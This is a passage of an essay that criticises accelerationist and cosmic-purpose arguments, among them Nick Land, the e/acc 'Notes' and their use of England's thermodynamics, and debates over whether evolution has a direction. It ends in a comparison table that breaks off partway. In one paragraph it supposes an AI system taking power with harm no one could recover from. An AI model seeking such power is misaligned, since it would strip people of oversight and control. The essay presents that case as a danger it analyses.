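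Most Americans want neither. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of slightly more than 2,000 adults, in which 67 per cent viewed a future run by AI negatively, 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. An AP-NORC poll from October, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that eight in ten want AI kept under human control. A majority can be wrong about what is valuable, but Sutton asked for a change that people choose, and most of these respondents would not choose it.

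## Effective accelerationism and the appeal to thermodynamics

The English philosopher Nick Land thinks that humanity's successor has been building itself for centuries in the form of capitalism. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must assemble itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity. A year later, in "Meltdown", he wrote that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

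The science fiction is based on a familiar economic feedback loop. Companies invest their profits in better machines, the machines bring in more profit, and anyone who stays out of the race falls behind. Land thinks this loop already behaves like an intelligence, since prices combine information and money moves where it will grow fastest. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, a conference talk, Land (2014) said the title named the one question behind all his work of the previous twenty years. He pointed out that defenders of free markets and AI researchers keep returning to the same ideas, such as spontaneous order and self-organisation, and he asked where the two were converging.

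In another 2014 text he called the loop's purpose "teleoplexy". People build firms and machines for their own ends, but the loop turns those ends into means for its own growth, without needing a god or a plan. Someone who founds a company to feed a family also helps capital to expand, and capital will keep whatever serves the expansion and drop the rest. Land adds in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that capital "revolutionizes itself" more thoroughly than any outside revolution could.

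Land is right that markets produce results nobody intended, but this doesn't show that markets have a purpose. Traffic jams also arise from many people's separate plans, and they have no purpose. Capital has so far grown by selling things to people, who decide what to buy and which laws companies must obey. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of Land's philosophy, grants that he follows real tendencies of capitalism but finds contradictions in his work that give reason to doubt his claim that capital breaks away from human subjectivity. That claim would be more plausible if machines owned property and traded with one another. Even then, Land would not have shown why anyone should help the process he describes.

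### From physics to the will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, adds the missing call to action in a much more cheerful tone. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos launched it in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing. In July 2022, Jezos and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, published the movement's argument as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The argument has seven main steps.

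1. *Life comes from dissipation.* Matter driven by an outside source of energy rearranges itself so as to capture that energy and preserve its own form. The *Notes* take this from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it dissipative adaptation.
2. *The universe has a preference.* It "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy able to do work, and turns it into more entropy.
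3. *Evolution is a special case.* More replicators use up free energy faster, so the universe favours whatever replicates best.
4. *Intelligence speeds this up.* It lets organisms find resources within a lifetime instead of over generations, and beyond some threshold it becomes conscious.
5. *Capitalism is a form of intelligence.* Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and competition directs resources to those most useful to civilisation. The *Notes* credit Land with this idea.
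6. *Competition works better than control.* Varied, free markets adapt to change, while central planners rely on models too simple for the system they want to steer.
7. *People should help.* They should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, and work to move intelligence onto non-biological hardware so that it can spread to the stars.

The argument depends largely on a change of wording between the second step and the seventh. The second step is about turning free energy into entropy, but in the seventh, civilisations are supposed to turn free energy into "utility". A forest fire turns a great deal of free energy into entropy without being useful to anyone. If utility means what is good for people or other conscious beings, physics does not measure it, and if it means only further growth, the reader still needs a reason to want the growth.

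### What it costs to make a copy

England's best-known result concerns how much heat self-replication must release. No law of motion prevents a broken egg from reassembling and jumping back onto the table, but this is very improbable because the heat and sound that spread into the room would have to return at exactly the right moment. In the 1990s the physicist Gavin Crooks found a precise relation between this improbability and the heat. A process that gives off heat *q* to surroundings at temperature *T* is e^(*q*/*kT*) times as likely as the same process run backwards. The constant *k* converts temperature to energy, and *kT* is roughly the energy of a molecule's random motion. With *q* = 10*kT*, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

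That relation holds for exact arrangements of atoms. Biologists deal with conditions such as "one bacterium" or "two bacteria", each of which covers an enormous number of arrangements. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, averaged over these arrangements and found that the total entropy a change produces must be at least the logarithm of its forward probability divided by its backward probability. He then applied this to something that copies itself. Let *g* be the rate at which one replicator makes a copy, and let δ be the rate at which a new copy falls apart. In a very short time d*t*, the probabilities are *g*d*t* and δd*t*, so d*t* cancels and the result is

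*q*/*kT* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/δ).

Here *q* is the average heat released per copy, and Δ*s* is the entropy change, in units of *k*, within the system, which includes the replicator and its food. Suppose copies form a million times faster than they fall apart, and the internal entropy does not change. Since ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, each copy must release at least 13.8*kT* of heat, which is less than a cell obtains by splitting one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. If copies formed a trillion times faster than they fell apart, the minimum would only double.

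England compared the bound with real replicators. For an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and takes about four years to break down, he estimated that copying must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The reaction releases about 10. DNA is so durable that the same reaction at the same speed would have to release at least 16, which is more than it can supply. The gut bacterium *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum he estimated for it.

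His formula also suits e/acc badly because nothing in it favours a brain, let alone a civilisation meant to last for billions of years. A replicator can raise its maximum growth rate by releasing more heat, or by becoming simpler or less durable, since both reduce the minimum heat it must release to make a copy. England describes being "more prone to spontaneous degradation" as one strategy for success, and suggests that fragility may have given RNA an advantage over DNA before cells existed.

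### A dispute about the decay rate

England defines δ as the rate at which a copy turns back into the exact ingredients that made it, as if a bacterium became sugar and oxygen again. Real bacteria die and leave waste behind. England therefore assumed that true reversal is slower than ordinary decay, which let him substitute an observed decay rate and get a weaker but still valid bound.

Kolchinsky (2024) objects in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that this assumption can fail. In the RNA example, ordinary decay takes years, but chemists have seen the reversal take about a minute per unit of the chain when one by-product is highly concentrated. He also argues that no replicator can have both a fixed growth rate and a fixed reversal rate per individual. If one did, he shows, the minimum dissipation per copy in a population of *n* would be ln(*g*/δ)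 + ln *n*. Since *n* can be arbitrarily large, making a single copy would require infinite dissipation.

The bound can also be true but almost uninformative. *E. coli* die at a rate of about one in 2,000 per generation, which gives a minimum of 7.6*kT* per division. By the estimate Kolchinsky uses, a division produces more than 40 billion times as much entropy. The figure of 13.8*kT* is therefore correct only for a replicator whose copies actually revert to their ingredients at a millionth of the copying rate, not for every fast-growing thing.

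The underlying physics is sounder. In *Biology and nonequilibrium*, Ruelle (2015) rederived England's general relation from different assumptions and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. Kolchinsky uses the same framework and disputes only its application to growth and decay. This gives the *Notes* little support, because the relation compares a process with its own reverse. A copying process that releases a lot of heat is very unlikely to run in reverse, but it doesn't follow that it was more likely to happen than a different process that would have released less.

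### Dissipative adaptation

England later compared different outcomes, and the *Notes* refer to this work. For example, when a group of molecules is exposed to flickering light, most rearrangements soon reverse themselves, but one that happens while the molecules are absorbing and releasing a lot of energy is hard to undo. Over time such changes can accumulate, and the molecules may end up looking well suited to the light, though nothing has selected them for it.

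*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical essay on the LessWrong forum, works through England's equation for which of two outcomes is more likely. Their relative likelihood depends on how close each outcome is to equilibrium with its surroundings, how easily each can revert, how much energy dissipates on average on the way to each, and how much that amount varies between routes. Higher average dissipation makes an outcome more likely if the other factors are equal, which they almost never are in a living system. Calculating those factors would require working out the chemistry in detail, which the general principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

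The essay applies the equation to the Earth, which eventually sends the energy it receives from sunlight back into space as heat, whether the light falls on a leaf or a rock. A planet does not need life to dissipate energy. Mercury, which is smaller than the Earth but nearer the Sun, takes in roughly the same total amount of sunlight and gives it off again without any organisms. Life may still be a likely product of certain chemical conditions, but we cannot predict which planets will have it from the amount of dissipation alone.

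In a 2015 paper, quoted in a comment on the essay, England himself writes that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time". He adds that the most likely outcome is sometimes a pile of broken shards rather than a goblet that goes on ringing. The second step of the *Notes* depends on the general assumption that he rejects.

The argument also depends on the theory applying to the universe as a whole. England's driven systems receive energy from an outside source, as the Earth does from the Sun, but the universe has no known outside source. Even if we ignore this problem, black holes produce by far the most entropy. The essay describes a civilisation that uses all the light of the Milky Way and one day steers two black holes apart to protect an inhabited system. Preventing that one merger keeps more entropy from forming than the civilisation could produce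 in many billions of years. If entropy were the measure of success, the civilisation should have let the black holes merge and the system's inhabitants die.

Teilhard held that the energy of mind was exempt from entropy. The *Notes* treat mind as a means of increasing entropy, which removes his conflict with physics but also his reason for thinking that mind will last. If the universe favours whatever uses up free energy fastest, that gives no evident reason to expect minds to survive once they have used it up.

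### A trend that asks for help

Even if physics favoured larger and smarter civilisations, the claim that people have a duty to help bring them about would still need an argument. The LessWrong essay points out that a person who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. As with Vernadsky's noosphere, a trend that is equally unavoidable needs no supporters, and if people can resist it, whether they should is a separate question. A reader's comment beneath the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because her body's nutrients can nourish younger living things, and who spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. The explanation may be true, but it does not justify withholding treatment.

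Some accelerationists reply that values evolve too. They argue that cultures spread if they value growth and dwindle if they don't, so people will eventually think they ought to do what thermodynamics makes probable. This is at most a prediction of what people will believe. A culture that approved of slavery might once have outgrown its neighbours, but that would not have made slavery right.

Adherents have described e/acc as a "meta-religion", and the *Notes* ask for "faith in the dynamical adaptation process". The *Notes* rely on this faith most when they discuss what may replace us. They tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which are clever but feel nothing, because such minds will be at an evolutionary disadvantage. England's bound does not support this claim, since it applies to an RNA molecule, which copies itself well and presumably feels nothing. Consciousness may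 help animals cope with new situations, but nobody knows whether a machine would need it to do the same. Faggella's symposium treated consciousness as a condition the successor should meet, while the *Notes* predict that competition will select for it.

They also argue that we would not exist if every species among our ancestors had feared "evolutionary forks". But both branches of a fork can survive, as the human and chimpanzee lineages have since they separated millions of years ago. People who worry about AI mostly object to the chance that a new branch will end the human one, rather than to the new branch itself.

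### The case for variety

The sixth step is the strongest part of the *Notes*, and it doesn't depend on the universe having preferences. It holds that nobody understands an economy or a new technology well enough to direct it from the centre. Officials learn about events late and through summaries, they tend to suppress differences that make their task harder, and if the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, the whole system goes wrong. Many independent experiments are safer, because some will succeed and people elsewhere can copy them. Growth also helps, since a richer society can afford more experiments and recover from more failures. Friedrich Hayek had made a similar case for markets in the 1940s without appealing to entropy.

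The *Notes* support this with a theorem, published in 1930 by the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher, that selection raises average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. If half the individuals in a population leave 1.1 offspring each and half leave 0.9, the average is 1. In the next generation the more fertile kind makes up 55 per cent of the population, and the average rises to 1.01. With figures of 1.2 and 0.8, the average would rise to 1.04, so doubling the spread makes the gain four times as large.

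But as the more fertile kind takes over, selection reduces the variety it depends on, and improvement stops unless new variants appear. Markets can also lose variety when one company buys or ruins its competitors. Someone who takes Fisher's theorem as a guide to policy therefore has a reason to want laws against monopoly, which are a form of control from above. T. H. Huxley's warning that the fittest need not be the best applies to companies too, since one that sells cigarettes can grow by making its customers dependent.

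Whether central control is the greater danger depends on what can go wrong. With most products, a bad experiment hurts a limited number of people and the rest learn from it. If an AI system took power, the harm would not be limited in this way, and nobody would be left in a position to learn from it. The *Notes* do not account for mistakes of this kind. But a government that alone controlled such a system could also make its rule permanent, and people who want to regulate AI need an answer to that. Faster development does not solve this problem, because few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and speed tends to concentrate power in their hands. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power might well want some kinds of AI to spread quickly and others to be delayed.

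The *Notes* suggest, in an aside, an archipelago of "network states" with different forms of government that compete for members. This would let people leave a system they disliked, but leaving would help them less if the states were free to release something that crossed every border.

### England, Verdon and the movement in 2026

England does not seem to have commented publicly on e/acc, but he has objected to a similar use of his work. Dan Brown's novel *Origin* (2017) features a fictional Jeremy England whose theory of life is supposed to make God unnecessary. The real England, who studies and lives by the Hebrew Bible, responded in *The Wall Street Journal*. He wrote that the language of physics "can never address everything that needs to be said about human life", and that physics can neither prove nor disprove that a creator speaks through events. By the same reasoning, physics cannot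 establish that the universe has a will for us to follow. England acknowledges a related limit in his 2013 paper. Atoms are not labelled as parent and offspring, so he holds that self-replication becomes visible only once an observer has decided what to count as a copy.

The movement gained a powerful ally in October 2023, when the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and listed both pseudonymous writers of the *Notes* among his "patron saints". Most of his manifesto is about prosperity, energy and free markets, and its argument does not depend on dissipative adaptation.

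Verdon still appeals to physics. He founded Extropic, which designs chips to compute with the random thermal motion most engineers try to suppress. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview recorded for the documentary *Machine God*, includes a section of more than twenty minutes on e/acc's "physics framework", as well as sections on the centralisation of power and whether to pause AI. The *Notes* are still online in 2026. Because e/acc has no membership or agreed creed, someone who uses the label may believe in a cosmic process that will leave humanity behind, or may only want cheaper electricity and fewer permits.

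## Does evolution have a direction? The evidence and the case for purpose

Effective accelerationists look for the direction of evolution in physics, where Jeremy England's results do not support them. Most earlier believers in cosmic purpose looked in the history of life, which at first appears to support them. Almost all organisms were single cells for about the first three billion years, animals came much later, and humans, the only species that builds telescopes, came last. Biologists accept this order of events but disagree about whether anything in evolution pushes lineages in that direction. The disagreement matters for the future because a trend driven by such a push would probably continue, while one produced by luck might not.

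### A wall on one side

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explains the pattern without assuming a drive toward complexity. In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), he argues that chemistry and physics made life begin about as simple as a living thing can be, at a lower limit he calls the "left wall" of complexity. Lineages that start near this limit have room to become more complex but almost none to become simpler. Even if they change at random, some will become more complex, so the complexity of the most complex organism alive will tend to rise.

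A coin-tossing game has the same result. Suppose sixteen lineages start at complexity 1, the lowest possible value. At each step, each lineage tosses a fair coin and moves up one for heads or down one for tails, except that a lineage at 1 stays there if it gets tails. After four steps, on average, six lineages will be at 1, four at 2, four at 3, one at 4 and one at 5. The average complexity has risen from 1 to about 2.2, although the coin favours neither direction. The average would reach about 8 after a hundred steps and about 80 after ten thousand, but the most common value would still be 1.

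In Gould's account, bacteria are the lineages that stayed near 1. They have been the most common form of life since the earliest fossils, and he expects them to remain so for as long as the Earth lasts. He adds that many lineages, especially parasites, become simpler, but we hardly notice because they move into a region that is already full.

The argument shows that a rising maximum is not evidence of a drive, though a drive may still exist. It is also compatible with Julian Huxley's claim about progress, which concerned only the highest level reached. But it removes the reason to expect the lineage at the top to keep rising. In the game, a lineage that has reached 80 is as likely to go down next as up. The biologist Daniel McShea has pointed out that if primates became more intelligent only because the early ones had little intelligence to lose, then a species as intelligent as ours is as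 likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

### Driven and passive trends

McShea calls a trend *driven* if most lineages tend to change in the same direction, and *passive* if the average shifts only because a limit blocks change in the other direction. He proposed three tests to tell them apart.

1. *The minimum.* In a driven trend the simplest members of a group usually disappear as everything moves up. If the coin came up heads 60 per cent of the time, then after ten thousand steps the lineages would cluster around 2,000 and none would remain near the wall. In a passive trend the minimum stays where it was.
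2. *Subgroups far from the wall.* In a passive trend, a subgroup that began well away from the wall should spread about equally in both directions. In a driven trend it should lean the same way as the whole group.
3. *Ancestors and descendants.* Researchers compare many pairs and count how often the descendant has more of the trait than its ancestor. This is the most direct test, but true ancestors are hard to identify among fossils.

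Gould cites two studies that were the first to look for a bias toward complexity in groups that could have become either simpler or more complex. McShea examined the backbones of mammals, and George Boyajian examined the folded seams in the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid. Neither found a bias.

The palaeontologist Bruce MacFadden found that horses stayed between about 10 and 50 kilograms for their first 35 million years. After that, some lines became larger, some stayed the same and some shrank. This contradicts the textbooks that long used horses as proof that lineages grow steadily larger. Living horses happen to belong to a large line. If a dwarf line had survived instead, nobody would have thought of horses as an example of growth.

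Complexity is hard to measure because the word covers several things. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, separates four kinds: the number of different parts in an animal, the number of different interactions among those parts, the number of levels of parts nested within parts, and the number of levels of interactions nested within interactions. An animal can score high on one and low on another, so McShea sees no way to say whether a human is more complex overall than a trilobite, an extinct sea creature with a segmented shell. He found good evidence of a trend across all animals in only one of the four kinds, and only early in their history. He also counts parts whether or not they work, so a wrecked car is as complex as one that runs. Leaving out function makes complexity measurable, but it also means that a more complex animal is not necessarily a better one.

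McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon later argued in *Biology's First Law* (2010) that the parts of organisms do tend to become more varied. The pickets of a new fence look alike, but over the years each one collects its own stains and chips. In the same way, an organism's parts should become less alike unless selection keeps them similar. If McShea and Brandon are right, evolution has a kind of direction, but it comes from accumulated accidents, and selection often works against it.

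### Bodies and brains

Cope's rule, named after the nineteenth-century palaeontologist Edward Drinker Cope, is the claim that lineages tend to evolve larger bodies. In *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015), Noel Heim and colleagues tested it on 17,208 genera of marine animals from the past 542 million years. They estimated body volumes from photographs and drawings in a fifty-volume treatise on fossil invertebrates. According to Stanford News (2015), their data include nearly 75 per cent of all marine genera in the fossil record.

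The average volume rose 150-fold. The maximum rose more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of ten. A minimum that does not rise suggests a passive trend, but the researchers found that neither random drift from a small starting size nor widespread selection for larger size within populations explained the pattern. Most of the increase occurred because classes of larger animals branched into more genera. In the same way, the average height in a country would rise if tall families had more children, even if no child were taller than its parents. Size in the sea therefore has a real direction that is more than an effect of a lower limit on size, but most lineages need not have followed it.

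Teilhard measured evolution by brains rather than bodies. Brains rot, so researchers measure the space inside fossil skulls. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues did this in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022) for mammals from the ten million years after the dinosaurs' extinction. Brains became smaller relative to bodies during that time because bodies grew faster. Several groups of mammals later evolved larger brains independently.

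The evolutionary record contains decreases in brain size as well as the increases on which Teilhard relied. In *Bigger is not always better* (2005), Kamran Safi, Marc Seid and Dina Dechmann compared bats and concluded that relative brain size had decreased in fast fliers and increased in species that manoeuvre through cluttered habitats. *Myotragus*, an extinct goat-like animal that lived on the Balearic Islands without large predators, had a brain about half as large as those of relatives its size. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so an animal that gains little from a larger brain may leave more offspring if its brain is smaller.

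### Would it happen again?

Gould thought that if we could rewind the history of life like a tape and play it again, the result would be completely different. Humans exist, he said, only because thousands of events happened as they did. One small swimming creature related to us is among the rarest fossils in the best-preserved deposit of early animals, and if its kind had died out, there might have been no vertebrates. If an asteroid had not struck the Earth, dinosaurs might still dominate the land.

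The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who had helped to describe the fossils on which Gould based this view, drew the opposite conclusion. He points to convergence, the independent evolution of similar solutions in separate lineages. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, although their last common ancestor did not. He explains such cases by selection and the limited number of designs that work, without Bergson's vital impulse. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he extends the argument to microbes. Bacteria and archaea, another group of simple cells, evolved rotating tails separately. As the subtitle of *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003) suggests, he thinks that something like us was bound to evolve on Earth, though life itself may be very rare.

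Convergence shows that lineages often arrive at similar solutions, but a list of repeated inventions doesn't show how many inventions happened only once. Convergence also supports many conclusions besides his. Crows and apes both solve problems with tools, so in a sense evolution has produced cleverness more than once, but repetition alone doesn't make cleverness its goal. Parasites have also lost their digestive systems more than once, and nobody considers that loss a goal of evolution.

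Biologists can replay evolution with bacteria because they can freeze samples and revive them years later. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* in separate flasks, with a little glucose as food and plenty of citrate, which these bacteria normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. After 15 years one population evolved the ability to eat citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the other eleven had done so after 30 years. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) reports that bacteria that could not eat citrate survived beside the citrate eaters for more than 10,000 generations before dying out, partly by living on carbon compounds that the citrate eaters released.

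In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski investigated why the ability was so rare. If it needed only a single, extremely rare mutation, samples from every stage of the population's history should have about the same small chance of producing it. The researchers tested this by restarting evolution from frozen samples of different ages. No citrate eaters arose among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original strain or 9 trillion cells from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often. The researchers concluded that an earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made the ability more likely to evolve.

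*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* distinguishes two meanings of "contingent": simply unlikely, or dependent on an earlier event and fairly likely after it. Blount and colleagues found the second kind of contingency. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute how others have interpreted that result. Their group had selected directly for citrate use and obtained it within 100 generations. Minnich supports intelligent design, but the experiment has to be judged on its own merits, and it shows that a step can be rare in one environment and easy in another. It doesn't refute the replays, which compared samples under the same conditions. Neither experiment can be used to estimate how likely brains are to evolve, because a brain wouldn't help bacteria in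 a flask.

### Hard steps to intelligence

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought humanlike intelligence "utterly improbable". Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) recounts that he asked why it had arisen only once if it was so useful. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter expressed a similar doubt mathematically. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years, and Carter saw no reason why the time evolution needs should be so close to the time a star burns. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to be on a younger planet. He therefore suggested that it usually takes far longer than any star allows, so only a few lucky planets ever have observers.

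Carter attributed the delay to one or two "hard steps", and later argued for more in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), which defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". On planets where every step succeeds, the last tends to come late. If there are four steps, the chance of having completed them all grows roughly as the fourth power of time, so only one in sixteen of the planets that finish before the deadline does so in the first half of the time available. The Earth may become uninhabitable in about a billion years, long before the Sun burns out, so we have arrived after roughly 80 per cent of the time available, which fits the model well.

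*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps, and offers an alternative in which the Earth caused the delay. People need at least 53 per cent of today's level of oxygen to live anywhere permanently. The atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, so for 91 per cent of the planet's history humans could not have existed, however fast evolution went.

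They also question whether an event that appears only once in the record must have been improbable. Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without a trace. The first lineage to succeed may have taken all the available space, or changed the planet so much that no other lineage could follow. For example, about 100 million years ago an amoeba turned a captured bacterium into an organelle for photosynthesis, which biologists had long believed only the ancestors of plants and algae had done. Only three species of these amoebae are known, and if they had lived a billion years earlier we would probably never have learned of them. Our ancestors may also have kept rivals out of the niche for intelligence, as Huxley had thought.

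Mills and colleagues do not claim that they have refuted Carter or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet caused long delays but keeps the hard steps. When he adds the delays to Carter's model, he still gets two or three hard steps. His candidates include the origins of complex cells and of photosynthesis that releases oxygen. It is also uncertain how quickly oxygen should build up. Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025), in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*, describe a model in which the earlier this photosynthesis evolves, the longer the atmosphere takes to fill with oxygen.

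Astronomers may be able to decide between the two views by analysing the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects astronomers to find some planets with microbes but probably none with such an atmosphere. Neither view involves a push toward intelligence. Watson thinks we were lucky, while Mills and colleagues think a rise in oxygen removed an obstacle but did not cause what followed.

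### A law of increasing function?

Some researchers do think something pushes evolution in a direction. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) proposes a law of nature that covers stars and minerals as well as organisms. All three have many parts that can combine in many ways, and some combinations last longer or work better than others. Under this law, a system's functional information increases when many of its possible configurations undergo selection for a function.

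Functional information, a measure the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003, is −log₂*F* bits, where *F* is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a given task at least as well as the one being measured. For example, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible strands of RNA ten units long. If 1,024 of them bind to a certain molecule at least as well as a given strand does, *F* is about one in a thousand and the strand has 10 bits. If no other strand binds as well, it has 20. Szostak measured functional information in the laboratory and found that it rose as he selected better and better binders.

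Nobody can do the calculation outside such simple cases. Wong and colleagues say so, and their co-author Robert Hazen concedes in Quanta Magazine that it is impossible even for a single living cell. He points out that nobody can calculate the exact motions of the asteroid belt either, yet engineers still steer spacecraft through it. The analogy is too favorable to the law, because engineers can check their approximations against the asteroids' actual positions. The astrobiologist Sara Walker objects that she cannot see what experiment would show whether the law is right.

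The biologist Michael Lynch is harsher about recent proposals of this sort by physicists, chemists and geologists. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), he writes that their numerical indices are flawed "to the point of being devoid of meaning" and that the proposals wrongly assume selection always favors complexity. Lynch has long argued that much of the complexity in the genomes of large organisms built up because selection in small populations was too weak to remove it.

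In simple cases the law is nearly true by definition, since choosing strands that bind better means choosing strands that fewer others can match. It also doesn't imply an overall direction, because functional information always refers to a particular function. A cave fish that loses its eyes has less functional information for seeing and perhaps more for living in the dark, and there is no rule for adding the two. If selection favoured intelligence, the law would predict more of it, but biologists would still have to explain why selection favoured it.

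### Complexity, intelligence and consciousness

Believers in cosmic purpose usually need evolution to lead to intelligence, and many also need it to lead to consciousness. Evidence about complexity does not show whether evolution leads to either. Biologists have measured some kinds of complexity, such as the variety of bones in a backbone. They have only rough substitutes for measuring intelligence. Brain size is one, but an elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's. Puzzles and learning tests are better, but they work only on living animals, and Mills and colleagues note that "intelligence" has no standard definition. They do find components of intelligence in widely separated groups of animals. The octopus, for example, uses tools, although its last common ancestor with humans was probably a tiny marine worm.

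Nobody has measured consciousness in any lineage over time, because it leaves no fossils and scientists have no agreed test for it even in living animals. We also cannot infer it from complexity. A rainforest has far more kinds of parts than a mouse, but few people think it is more conscious. Teilhard proposed as a law that consciousness rises with complexity, but so far biologists can measure only complexity, and only partly.

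### Nagel and Goff

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argues in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) that the standard account of evolution does not explain consciousness. He accepts that species descend from common ancestors, and he does not believe in God. But he argues that a complete physical description of a brain would leave out what it is like to be the creature that has it. If so, explaining how bodies evolved does not explain why some creatures are conscious. Nagel thinks the standard account also fails to explain our ability to reason and to recognise what is good. He also thinks an adequate explanation must show that conscious creatures were likely to appear, because their existence is too important to be a fluke.

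Nagel therefore suggests, tentatively, that nature may contain teleological laws. Under ordinary physical laws, the present state determines what happens next, or the odds of it. A teleological law would make some possible next steps more likely because they lead toward a certain outcome, such as life or mind. Nobody would have to intend that outcome. Unlike Tipler's teleology, such a law would actually bias events.

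Many philosophers reject Nagel's first premise and expect neuroscience to explain consciousness eventually. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober instead challenged the demand that mind must have been likely. *Remarkable Facts* (2012), his review of the book, argues that a remarkable event can have a good explanation and still have been improbable. For example, two people may marry because they met after each missed a train on the same evening, which explains the marriage without showing that it was likely. The dispute over hard steps also bears on Nagel's demand. Intelligent creatures may have been likely without any teleological law if Mills and colleagues are right, or a fluke if Watson is right. Nagel would answer that neither view explains why such creatures are conscious. That is true, but a teleological bias toward them would only make their brains more likely, without explaining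 why having such a brain feels like anything.

The British philosopher Philip Goff begins with physics in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023). Hydrogen turns 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy when it fuses, a figure that depends on the strength of the force inside atomic nuclei. By a common estimate, at 0.6 per cent there would be no elements heavier than hydrogen, and at 0.8 per cent no hydrogen would have survived the Big Bang. Several other constants also seem to lie in the narrow range that allows life. Goff argues that this would be an astonishing coincidence if the constants had nothing to do with value, but that we should expect it if they are as they are because they make valuable things possible. He concludes that the evidence strongly favours some kind of cosmic purpose. He rejects an all-powerful and good God because there is so much suffering in the world, and prefers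 the idea that the universe itself is conscious and has limited power to pursue what is good.

The usual reply is that there may be a vast number of universes with different constants, and that we naturally find ourselves in one that allows life. Goff calls this a mistake about probability. Someone who walks into a casino and sees a double six should not conclude that people are rolling dice in many other rooms, because other rolls would not make this one more likely. His critics answer that, unlike the casino visitor, who could have seen any roll, we could only have observed a universe that allows observers. Philosophers still disagree. A more basic doubt is whether we can assign odds to the constants at all, when we have only one universe to examine and no theory of how it got them.

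Goff's argument concerns only the conditions under which life began, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that evolution has a direction. The universe's constants could suit life because life is good, and evolution could still wander like the lineages in the coin game. Nagel's laws would act on evolution directly, but he offers no measurement that would reveal them, and the trends biologists have measured can be explained without them.

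Nagel and Goff both think that purpose would give human life a larger meaning, but neither concludes that humans should be replaced. Nagel describes our lives as part of "the universe gradually waking up and becoming aware of itself", an image that Huxley and Kurzweil also used. Goff hopes that people can contribute to the purpose of the universe by making the world better, partly through politics.

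## What the versions share, where they differ and who influenced whom

Most believers in cosmic purpose before Nagel and Goff described where the process would lead and what people should do about it. The table compares ten versions.

| Version | What drives the process | What it ends in | What becomes of individual people | Is success guaranteed? | What humans must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
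| Fedorov | Human reason and labour, working against blind nature | Everyone who ever lived, alive again and settled across space | All of them return in the body | No | Raise the dead |
| Tsiolkovsky | Advanced beings who spread and remove imperfect life | A cosmos of happy, perfect beings | They die, but their atoms enter happier bodies | Yes for the cosmos, no for Earth | Perfect themselves and settle space |
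| Vernadsky | Living matter, then science | A planet that human thought transforms | He does not say | Unclear | Manage the biosphere |
| Teilhard | Radial energy, which Omega attracts | The union of minds in Omega | Each survives and becomes more distinct | "Infallibly", though he later made this depend on faith | Unite through love and research |
| Julian Huxley | Natural selection, then human choice | No final state | They die after taking part | No | Develop their capacities and steer evolution |
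| Tipler | The laws of physics | Unlimited computation in a collapsing universe | They return as simulations | Yes | Spread life through the universe |
| Kurzweil | Accelerating returns | A universe full of intelligence | They merge with machines | Nearly | Keep improving technology |
| Sutton | The search for intelligence, and the power it brings | Designed minds in control | They may lose power or die out | Succession is, a good result is not | Accept the change with pride |
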